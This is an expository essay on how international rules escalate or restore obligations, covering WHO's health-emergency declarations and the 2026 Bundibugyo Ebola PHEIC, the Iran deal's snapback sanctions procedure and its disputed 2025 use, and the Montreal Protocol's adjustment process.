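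In January, the divided committee complained that it could only declare an emergency or not declare one, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. An all-or-nothing alert gives cautious experts a reason to wait, because declaring too soon sets off the full alarm and may make the next one less credible. With a lower level, WHO could have warned governments on 23 January without finding that the event already met the full definition. However, governments that ignored the highest alert in February 2020 might well have ignored a lower one too, and might have treated it as permission to wait for the higher one.

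### The 2024 amendments and the opt-out rule

*The New IHR Amendments 2024* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) traces the reforms to weaknesses that the pandemic exposed. WHO's members began negotiating changes to the regulations and a separate Pandemic Agreement at the same time. They proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations. The talks nearly collapsed, but members adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of their annual assembly.

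The main change to the alert system was a new level above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely to and within several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The fourth condition is that the event requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies, using the same procedure as for a PHEIC.

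The "high risk" wording lets the Director-General act before hospitals are full. The amendment also gives the word "pandemic" a legal definition, which it lacked in March 2020. But member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a level below the PHEIC like the one the committee had wanted in January 2020. A committee divided over a similar outbreak would therefore still have to choose between a PHEIC and no alert.

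Under WHO's constitution, amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object in time, whereas states are usually bound only by changes they accept. WHO's circular letter, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), began the period for objections on 19 September 2024. Most states had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the changes or enter reservations, and a later objection would have no effect. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for states that had let the deadline pass.

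Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had a longer timetable because they had rejected a change that WHO's members made in 2022. That change shortened the waiting period for future amendments from 24 months to 12, and the time for objecting from 18 months to ten. The four states could object to the 2024 amendments until 19 March 2026, and the amendments were not due to bind any of them before 19 September 2026.

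Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, counts eleven states that rejected the 2024 amendments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have done so for political reasons, mostly a belief that the regulations intrude on national sovereignty. The United States rejected the amendments even though its own proposals in January 2022 had started the process. The other seven states (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it.

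The opt-out rule, which treats inaction as consent, still brought in well over a hundred states within 16 months of the amendments' adoption, probably far faster than ratification would have. But as the seven provisional rejections show, a careful government has to reject amendments it supports if its parliament cannot finish considering them within ten months. Burci suggests that, in hindsight, shortening the period may have been unwise. The rejections also leave a legal question for the next pandemic, since the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency while some states have not accepted that category. Those states would still be bound by the older rules on a PHEIC.

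### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak of Ebola disease in Ituri, a north-eastern province where armed groups are active. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. Two days later the Director-General declared a PHEIC, before convening a committee. For the outbreak announced in eastern Congo in 2018, the declaration came almost a year later, in 2019.

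WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasoning for each part of the definition. By 16 May, Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in at least three health zones. At least four health workers had died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever. Eight of the first 13 samples, taken in various areas, had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than officials had found. The Director-General considered the event extraordinary for these reasons and because of the insecurity, the movement of people and the lack of a vaccine.

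The virus had already spread internationally. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other. Both people had travelled from the DRC, with no apparent link between them, and one had died. WHO said an international response was needed to find out how far the virus had spread and to scale up surveillance and control.

The speed led to a small error. WHO's first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, and WHO corrected it the same day after a second test came back negative. The error did not affect the outcome, because the two cases in Kampala were enough to show international spread.

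The Director-General also determined that the event was not a pandemic emergency. WHO gave no reasons for that finding, although it had explained the PHEIC determination point by point. The outbreak probably had not spread widely enough. Three days later, WHO (2026) rated the risk as high in the two countries and the surrounding region but low for the world, and two imported cases in one neighbouring state are hard to describe as wide spread "to and within multiple States". But the definition also covers events at "high risk" of such spread, which could have supported the opposite finding, so an explanation would have been especially useful.

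This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before a committee met. Tedros relied on paragraph 2 of Article 12, under which, if the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the committee's views are needed only on the recommendations. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries, and he publicly thanked the two governments for their frankness about the risk. A critic could cite paragraph 4, which lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider when deciding. But this probably means that he must consider such advice if it exists, since paragraph 2 would otherwise make little sense. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both of his findings, so nobody had much reason to pursue the objection.

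WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the recommendations that followed on 22 May, which vary with each state's exposure. The DRC and Uganda were to report cases daily, follow each contact for 21 days and screen departing travellers. Countries sharing a land border with either were to prepare laboratories and response teams and investigate any suspicious cluster within 24 hours. WHO did not recommend that any country suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers from the affected states. It asked all states to report quarterly on what they had done, which helps it notice when governments ignore its advice but does not let it make them follow it.

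The outbreak still grew, and by 12 August it had killed 2,186 people. WHO (2026) called it the largest Ebola outbreak ever documented in the DRC. The committee met again on 18 August and advised that the event was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency, and the Director-General agreed. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, and expressed "grave concern" about the rapid growth in the DRC. Six days after the meeting, the Independent Panel published a statement whose title began *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

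At the committee's third meeting, on 17 November, WHO (2026) reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in 67 health zones across eight provinces. Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 has been larger, and Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that infections and deaths were rising about twice as fast as in that epidemic's first six months. The Director-General kept the PHEIC in place on the committee's advice, and on 27 November WHO (2026) issued updated recommendations that called for better security and faster research.

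Nobody knows how the outbreak would have gone without the early declaration, so we can't conclude that it achieved nothing. Uganda faced the same virus under the same alert and stopped it after about 20 cases. Although the Director-General acted within two days of the outbreak's announcement, the declaration still came late, because the virus had already been circulating undetected for some time. A widely used rapid-testing machine cannot detect it.

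A declaration could not provide most of what the DRC lacked afterwards. Attacks on health workers kept response teams out of some areas, and some staff had reportedly gone unpaid since August. Donors had pledged about $2.9 billion, according to Daily Sabah, but had paid out less than half of it by November. The regulations oblige states to help one another only within their own laws and available resources, so a donor that pays late or never is unlikely to be in breach.

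## How did the Iran deal's snapback restore sanctions without a vote in favour?

WHO's Director-General can declare a health emergency over the affected government's objection, but the declaration obliges states to do very little. UN sanctions bind every member state, but any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead let a permanent member restore sanctions by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted.

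Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Together they required Iran to stop enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, the core of a bomb. They also imposed an arms embargo, banned trade in missile technology and froze the assets of listed people and companies. On 14 July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The American ambassador told the Council that Iran would cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two thirds and give up 98% of its enriched uranium. In return, the UN would lift its sanctions.

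This bargain was risky for the Western governments under the Council's ordinary rules. If Iran cheated after the sanctions were lifted, restoring them would require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The drafters could instead have suspended the sanctions for six months at a time and required a vote to renew each suspension. But then any permanent member could have ended the relief by vetoing the next renewal, without accusing Iran of anything. Few companies would have invested in Iran on those terms.

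### The reversed vote

The Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July in Resolution 2231, which United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces. Paragraphs 10 to 13 contain the procedure known as snapback:

1. A participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
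2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The state that sent the notification can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved. The Council can also "decide otherwise", for example by allowing more time, but any permanent member can veto that decision too.

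Some invented votes show how the reversal works. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.

| Draft resolution | Votes | Result | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring sanctions back (ordinary procedure) | 13 for; Russia and China against | Vetoed | Stay lifted |
| Keep sanctions lifted (snapback) | 14 for; France against | Vetoed | Return |
| Keep sanctions lifted (snapback) | 8 for; 7 abstain | One vote short | Return |
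| Keep sanctions lifted (snapback) | 9 for; 6 abstain | Adopted | Stay lifted |

Under snapback, a single permanent member can bring the sanctions back by voting against a draft resolution to keep them lifted. To pass, the draft needs nine votes in favour and no vote against it from any of the five permanent members. The sanctions also return if the Council never votes, so Russia and China could not keep them lifted by delaying the vote.

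The notifying state also largely decides for itself whether the trigger has been met. The resolution does not define "significant", and the state needs only to believe that the breach is significant. IAEA inspectors were to monitor Iran and report any problem to the Council, but a participant could send a notification without a finding from them.

Iran, Russia and China could formally start snapback too. But if Iran complained that the United States had broken its promises, the same 30-day process would end with sanctions on Iran. Iran's only real remedy for an American breach was to stop keeping its own commitments.

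The drafters used a similar default to protect approved nuclear sales to Iran. The Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's participants, reviewed proposals to sell Iran sensitive items. Its recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

Companies received a limited assurance that the restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts they had signed while the relief lasted, provided the contracts were consistent with the deal and with the old resolutions. A company therefore could not count on finishing a contract that the old sanctions would have forbidden.

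### The deal's own dispute steps and the expiry date

Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* sets out the JCPOA's own complaints procedure. A participant took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle it. The foreign ministers then had another 15 days. If they failed, an Advisory Board could give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, and the commission had five more to consider it. If the complainant was still dissatisfied, it could then notify the Security Council. These steps took 50 days if they were followed in sequence without extensions, and the Council's 30 days came after that.

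Under paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231, all the resolution's provisions would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption day. The Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear programme, and snapback would no longer be available. Under paragraph 9, however, the resolution would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned.

A participant that wanted to use snapback therefore had to notify the Council by mid-September 2025. If the dispute steps were compulsory, it had to start them by about the end of July.

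### The American attempt of 2020

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the Trump administration asked the UN Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. On 20 August, six days after the vote, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

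The United States based its case on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which names it in a list of "JCPOA participants". The Council had never amended the list. The United States argued that it could leave the deal, which it regarded as a political commitment, and still keep a right granted by a binding resolution.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. They held that a participant must take part in the deal, and that the United States had stopped doing so. The White House had titled its May 2018 order "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". John Bolton, who strongly opposed the deal and was Trump's national security adviser during the withdrawal, also argued in 2020 that the United States had no standing to use the deal's provisions.

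The American argument had some basis in the text, because the list in paragraph 10 reads like a definition. But the participants were given the power to notify so that they could enforce a bargain among themselves. Under the American reading, a state could abandon that bargain and still use the enforcement clause against a state that had stayed in it.

Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency that August, said that the members had not reached a consensus and that it would take no action. Nobody put a draft resolution to a vote. The United States announced on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government acted on this, and the Secretary-General said he could not proceed while the sanctions' status was uncertain. The United Nations' *facilitator report* records a later statement in which the remaining participants called Resolution 2231 "fully in force"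 and discussed a possible American return to the deal. The Biden administration withdrew the snapback claim in February 2021.

The procedure did not allow members to block snapback by voting against it. In 2020, the other members blocked it by denying that a valid notification existed, so that the 30 days never began. Russia and China made the same kind of argument in 2025, with much less support.

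### The thirty days in 2025

Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, summarised the IAEA's findings for the Security Council and said Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal by 23 February 2021 (DiCarlo, 2025, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*). France, Germany and the United Kingdom waited more than four years after that date before using snapback. They had reason to wait, because a notification would bring back all the sanctions at once, and Iran had said in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds to abandon its commitments. Snapback was more useful to them as a threat until its expiry date approached.

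In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The three European governments then offered to postpone the expiry if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They sent their notification on 28 August, saying that Iran had not engaged with the offer.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a September briefing from an organisation that follows the Council's work, summarises the evidence France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave in their letter. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. Several hundred kilograms of it were enriched to 60% purity, not far below the level used in weapons. Outsiders could not account for that material after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. The three countries also cited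 thousands of advanced centrifuges, enrichment at sites where the deal prohibited it, and Iran's restrictions on monitoring.

China, Iran and Russia rejected the notification in a joint letter on 2 September. South Korea, then president of the Council, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September but did not yet schedule a vote. The next day in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. The agreement contained no deadlines, and the Europeans did not think it met their demands.

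The Council voted on South Korea's draft on 19 September. Mishra reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained (Guyana and South Korea). The nine were Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

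China and Russia tried again on 26 September with a draft that would have extended the deal and the resolution for six months. Russia's first version would also have stopped the Council from considering the matter during the extension, so the Europeans could not have used snapback. The sponsors removed that clause, but Western members still objected that the draft asked Iran for nothing in return. Every member voted as it had a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

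Both drafts fell five votes short, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. Reversing the vote still mattered because Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution restoring sanctions, even if the nine states that opposed the drafts had provided the nine votes it needed.

The old resolutions took effect again at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. It was still the evening of 27 September in New York, which probably explains why DiCarlo gives the earlier date.

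### Were the sanctions legally restored?

The European case runs as follows:

1. A participant can start snapback by notifying the Council of an issue that it believes to be significant non-performance. Paragraph 11 sets no further condition.
2. France, Germany and the United Kingdom never left the deal, so they were participants in August 2025.
3. They sent their notification on 28 August, 51 days before the resolution was due to expire.
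4. The Council did not adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
5. The old resolutions therefore returned, which cancelled the expiry date.

Iran, Russia and China draw the opposite conclusion:

1. The deal is an annex to Resolution 2231, so a participant must complete the deal's dispute steps before it can notify the Council.
2. The Europeans began those steps in 2020 but did not complete them.
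3. They had also broken their own promises, by going along with American sanctions and keeping or imposing some of their own. A state that does not fulfil its side of a bargain cannot claim rights under it.
4. For either reason, the notification was void and the 30 days never began.
5. The old sanctions had therefore not returned by 18 October 2025, and the resolution expired on that date as planned.

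The two sides largely agree on how snapback works once a state has validly triggered it. Their dispute over the expiry date depends almost entirely on whether the letter of 28 August did so.

The wording of Resolution 2231 supports the Europeans' position on the dispute steps. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, whereas the snapback paragraphs contain binding decisions. Paragraph 11 also calls for the Council to consider "any opinion" from the Advisory Board, which suggests that the Council could vote without one.

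The deal itself is more helpful to Iran. According to a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, the process starts when one participant refers another's non-performance under the deal, well before anyone notifies the Council. Under the deal, a notification should also describe the sender's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. That could mean a participant must finish every step, but it seems more natural to read it as a duty to make a genuine attempt. The Europeans can point to the complaint they began in 2020, though a critic could reply that five years was long enough to finish a 50-day procedure.

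The three governments had also weakened their position earlier. Sedehi notes that when Iran reduced its compliance after the American withdrawal, they rejected its justification because Iran had not exhausted the same dispute procedure.

Iran also says the Europeans acted in bad faith in September 2025. Its foreign minister said he had addressed their concerns in Cairo and reached an understanding with France, but that American pressure then overturned it. The Europeans deny that Iran negotiated seriously. Even if Iran's account is right, paragraph 13 leaves it to the notifying state to tell the Council that the issue has been resolved, and none of the three European states did so.

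To support the argument about the Europeans' own breaches, Iran, Russia and China quoted an advisory opinion on Namibia from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, under which a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. But the court has been reluctant to dismiss a claim merely because the claimant has also behaved badly, so Sedehi thinks the argument works better as one about reciprocity and good faith. France denies that it ever violated the deal.

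If any breach by the notifying state were enough to cancel its rights, snapback would be almost unusable, because after years of bitter dispute the accused government could nearly always find a breach to allege. Testing only whether the notifying state is still in the deal is easier, and it fits the Europeans' position in both disputes, because the United States had left the deal by 2020 and they were still in it in 2025. This test is hard on Iran, however, which lost much of the trade it had expected from the deal when American sanctions returned, and then lost the UN sanctions relief as well.

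The European case seems stronger on the text, but no court has ruled on it, and the Council is too divided to settle the question.

### Sanctions without a working committee

This time the UN Secretariat acted. DiCarlo told the Council in December 2025 that the sanctions had returned and that officials had restored the sanctions committee's website and list of targets. She acknowledged that several states disputed the result. Russia asked for the announcement to be removed from the website, arguing that the Secretariat must not take sides among member states.

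The European Union restored its own matching sanctions on 29 September 2025. Russia and China regard the old resolutions as void. Sedehi expects other governments to use the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the resolutions.

The Secretariat could restore a website, but running the sanctions is the job of the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it. The committee adds people and companies to the sanctions list, considers exemptions and looks into violations. All fifteen Council members sit on it, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision by objecting within ten days. Even a meeting's agenda needs consensus. In 2015 Spain's ambassador had told the Council that he would be happy to see the committee disappear. Resolution 2231 contained no special rule for restarting its work.

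Russia and China have used their power to object. They opposed an American request to update the sanctions list in April 2026 and rejected the UN's candidates for the panel of experts that would investigate violations (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The dispute also stopped the Council from agreeing on chairs for its other committees. In August, members still had not settled that year's posts (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). Pakistan proposed separating the Iran committee from the rest so that the other appointments could go ahead (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*).

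In March 2026, while the committee's chair was vacant, the United States used its presidency of the Council to take on the chair's functions. It drafted the committee's regular report, and when Russia and China blocked the report, it convened a Council meeting on Iran anyway. Russia demanded a vote on the agenda and lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Procedural votes cannot be vetoed, so the majority could make the Council discuss the sanctions, although it could not make the committee enforce them. The United Nations transcript *Non-proliferation* shows that the Council divided by the same numbers in July, when both sides repeated their legal arguments.

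A new dispute followed in September. The IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Council for nuclear non-compliance, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Council met on 10 September after another vote of eleven to two. Iran's UN mission called the meeting an abuse of procedure and repeated that nobody had validly triggered snapback, according to Mehr News' *UNSC meeting abuse of authority to advance political agenda* (2026).

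A week later, an American draft to extend the expert panel's mandate for another year received eleven votes in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it. The panel had investigated violations before the 2015 deal, but it had not resumed work since snapback because the members had not agreed on whom to appoint. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the British ambassador said the sanctions themselves remained in force. That follows from the European reading, under which only the panel needed renewal, but the veto leaves the sanctions without UN investigators.

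The 2015 drafters reversed the default for only one decision, the return of the old resolutions. Appointing a chair, listing a company and renewing the expert panel still required either consensus or a resolution that Russia and China could veto. Although those two governments couldn't prevent the Europeans from activating snapback, they have kept the Council from enforcing the restored sanctions. The drafters could have reduced this problem by keeping a chair and expert panel in place during the dormant years, or by extending their terms automatically if snapback occurred.

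The United States accuses Russia of breaking the restored sanctions. VOA (2026), an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, cites a delivery of attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026. Russia does not accept that the resolutions were restored, and the committee that would normally examine the accusation cannot act.

Iran has not complied either. The old resolutions require it to suspend enrichment, but it rejects them and says it will not give up enrichment in any deal. Iran first responded to the return of the sanctions by saying it would suspend the Cairo agreement on inspections but remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). It formally withdrew from the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board demanded information and access (Security Council Report, *Iran*, December 2025).

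It is hard to say how much of this resulted from snapback. Iran had already restricted the inspectors before August 2025, and the bombing that June gave it another reason to do so. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, which damaged cooperation further. On 27 October 2026, the IAEA's head told the Council that inspectors were still working only at the Bushehr power plant and that Iran had not given them the access they needed to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

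The sanctions may still have some value in negotiations. In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting and begin talks on a nuclear agreement. The following month, France told the Council that only such an agreement would make it possible to consider lifting the sanctions. Under the European interpretation, lifting them now requires an ordinary resolution, which Britain, France or the United States can veto.

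## How does the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits as the science changes?

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments can set stricter limits than any in the original text without having to ratify them. The Iran resolution, by contrast, could only restore sanctions the Security Council had written years earlier.

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up to this layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but did not have to cut anything. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Both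 treaties now have 198 parties, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

### From an assessment to a binding limit

The procedure for an adjustment, a change to the controls on a substance that the treaty already lists, comes from Articles 2 and 6:

1. At least every four years, the parties assess their limits in the light of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand.
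2. If a party wants a change, the treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they can vote as a last resort.
4. The UN, as the treaty's depositary, notifies all parties of the decision. It binds them six months later, unless the decision sets another date.

A proposal therefore takes about a year to become law.

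One of the three panels assesses the state of the atmosphere, and another assesses the effects of extra ultraviolet light on people, crops and ecosystems. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines whether industry can manage without a chemical and at what cost. It has 19 members and draws on more than 150 volunteer experts.

The assessment reports do not oblige any government to act. Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties "may decide", on the basis of the assessments, whether to change the limits. Only the review must happen on schedule. If scientists found that ozone was disappearing twice as fast as expected, every existing limit would stay in place until the parties agreed on a new one. This is less of a problem here than in most treaties because many of the schedules already reduce the limits to zero.

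For one step, the original 1987 treaty made the stricter limit the default. It required a 50% cut in CFCs from mid-1998 unless the parties voted to stop it, by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. As with snapback, anyone who wanted to avoid the stricter outcome had to assemble the votes. The parties never tested this provision because they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out long before 1998.

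The voting rule for adjustments has also changed. In 1987, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of total consumption. The heaviest users could therefore together block a decision that almost everyone else supported. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) shows that the parties kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, so that two-thirds is 100. A proposal supported by 95 developing and 12 developed countries has 107 votes but fails because most developed countries oppose it. A proposal supported by 80 developing and 25 developed countries passes with 105.

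By July 2026 the parties had never voted on anything, so every adjustment up to then had passed by consensus. They came close to a vote that month, when the Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate for a seat on the committee that examines possible breaches. The treaty's executive secretary hoped to avoid a vote, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The parties then filled the seat by acclamation.

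A government that holds out alone knows the others could outvote it, so the voting rule may still have had some influence, though how much is hard to say. A state that lost a vote would be bound by the result, without the right to opt out that WHO members have. But it could leave the treaty on a year's notice or fail to comply, so the other governments had good reason to keep negotiating.

### Counting tonnes

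The limits apply to production and consumption, and the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which compares the ozone a tonne of it destroys with the ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. A country calculates its total for each group of chemicals by multiplying the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and adding the results.

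Methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and crops, originally had a value of 0.7, which the parties later lowered to 0.6. Take a country that makes 300 tonnes of it in a year, imports 900 and exports 200:

- Consumption: 300 + 900 − 200 = 1,000 tonnes
- Weighted at 0.7: 1,000 × 0.7 = 700
- Weighted at 0.6: 1,000 × 0.6 = 600

On paper, the country's consumption has fallen by a seventh, although its farmers use as much methyl bromide as before. The limit falls by the same proportion, provided that officials recalculate the base year with the new value. If the country also consumed 1,000 tonnes in the base year, a 25% cut means a limit of 525 under the old value and 450 under the new one, and both equal 750 tonnes of methyl bromide.

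That happens because methyl bromide is alone in its group. In a group with several substances, the values affect how much of each a country can use. A country with a weighted limit of 500 for CFCs could use 500 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a value of 1, or 625 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a value of 0.8. If the parties revised the value of CFC-113, the permitted tonnage would change even though the limit stayed the same. The treaty therefore treats a new value as an adjustment, and the parties have to decide on it even when the scientists all agree.

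### Cutting CFCs, from half to zero

| Decision | CFC cuts for developed countries, from 1986 levels | What scientists had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Models predicted ozone loss; a hole had appeared over Antarctica, but its cause was in dispute |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | CFCs caused the hole, and ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere |
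| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 | Ozone was also falling in spring and summer, when people are outdoors |

The 1987 negotiators knew about the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported two years earlier, but they set it aside because nobody had established the cause. Aircraft were taking measurements over Antarctica in the same weeks that governments were finishing the treaty. The results, which tied the missing ozone to chlorine, came too late to affect the treaty.

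In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, published its reanalysis of the world's ozone records. It found that ozone had declined by 1.7% to 3% since 1969 over a band of the northern hemisphere that includes most of Europe and the United States, and by more in winter. Models had not predicted so large a loss. The first assessments under the treaty, in 1989, concluded that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country made the 50% cut, and that only a complete phase-out could eventually close the ozone hole. The parties agreed to a complete phase-out in London in 1990.

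The 1991 assessments found ozone loss in spring and summer, and the technical experts reported that developed countries could give up nearly all CFCs by the mid-1990s. The parties brought the phase-out forward by four years in Copenhagen.

The order of events suggests that the science drove the decisions, though not always through the treaty's own procedure. The Ozone Trends Panel was not a treaty body, and it reported before the treaty was in force. Governments also acted before the parties agreed to tighter limits. The European Community decided on a phase-out in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush announced an end-1995 deadline for the United States in February 1992. The parties then turned these decisions into a single obligation for all developed countries, including some that might otherwise have waited to benefit from other countries' cuts.

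Adjustments can also loosen a limit. In 2018 the parties allowed developed countries to keep using small amounts of some chemicals for a few purposes, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment and making rocket engines.

### When a chemical is not on the list

An adjustment can change the controls only on substances the treaty already lists. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Later adjustments for that substance also bind only those states.

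Delegates at the London meeting used both procedures. They sped up the CFC phase-out by an adjustment, which took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months later. They added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs by an amendment, which entered into force in August 1992, but only for the states that had ratified it.

Many manufacturers first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less, and the parties added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992. The 2006 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer outside the polar regions would recover about five years later than the previous assessment had estimated, partly because developing countries were making more HCFCs than expected. In September 2007 the parties responded by adopting an adjustment that tightened the limits. Developed countries already had to give up nearly all their HCFC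 use by 2020, but they now had to cut it by 75% rather than 65% by 2010. They also had to phase out production, which the treaty had previously only frozen. Developing countries, which previously had no limit until 2016, had to freeze their use in 2013 and cut it by 97.5% by 2030. The adjustment took effect in May 2008, less than eight months after the parties adopted it.

Many manufacturers then switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the treaty's list, so the parties needed an amendment to limit them. Small island states first proposed one in 2009, and the parties agreed on it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The Kigali Amendment commits countries to cut HFC consumption by about 80% or more by 2047, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. It entered into force in January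 2019. By July 2026 it had 173 ratifications, 25 short of the treaty's full membership, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Azerbaijan became bound only in 2026 and asked the other parties how it should apply limits that had begun years earlier. Iran had not ratified, and an Iranian official blamed American and Israeli attacks for the delay, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026).

This comparison makes amendments look somewhat worse than they are, because the Kigali negotiators had to bring a climate problem into an ozone treaty, while the 2007 decision only tightened controls on chemicals the treaty already covered. But even after everyone had agreed in Kigali, the amendment still had to be ratified, which left gaps that the 2007 adjustment did not.

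Scientific evidence also does not always lead to a proposal. Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from farming, is the most important ozone-depleting emission that the treaty doesn't control. In July 2026 Lesotho asked the parties only to request more information on it from the panels. Bahrain and several other governments objected that developing countries already had enough to do and that their farmers depended on it. Russia denied that the gas had any connection with atmospheric ozone, which contradicts decades of research. Lesotho withdrew the request, saying it needed to consult other African states and might resubmit it.

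### How much of the success is due to the procedure?

The parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The adjustment procedure let them tighten the limits this quickly, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to, because it never required them to.

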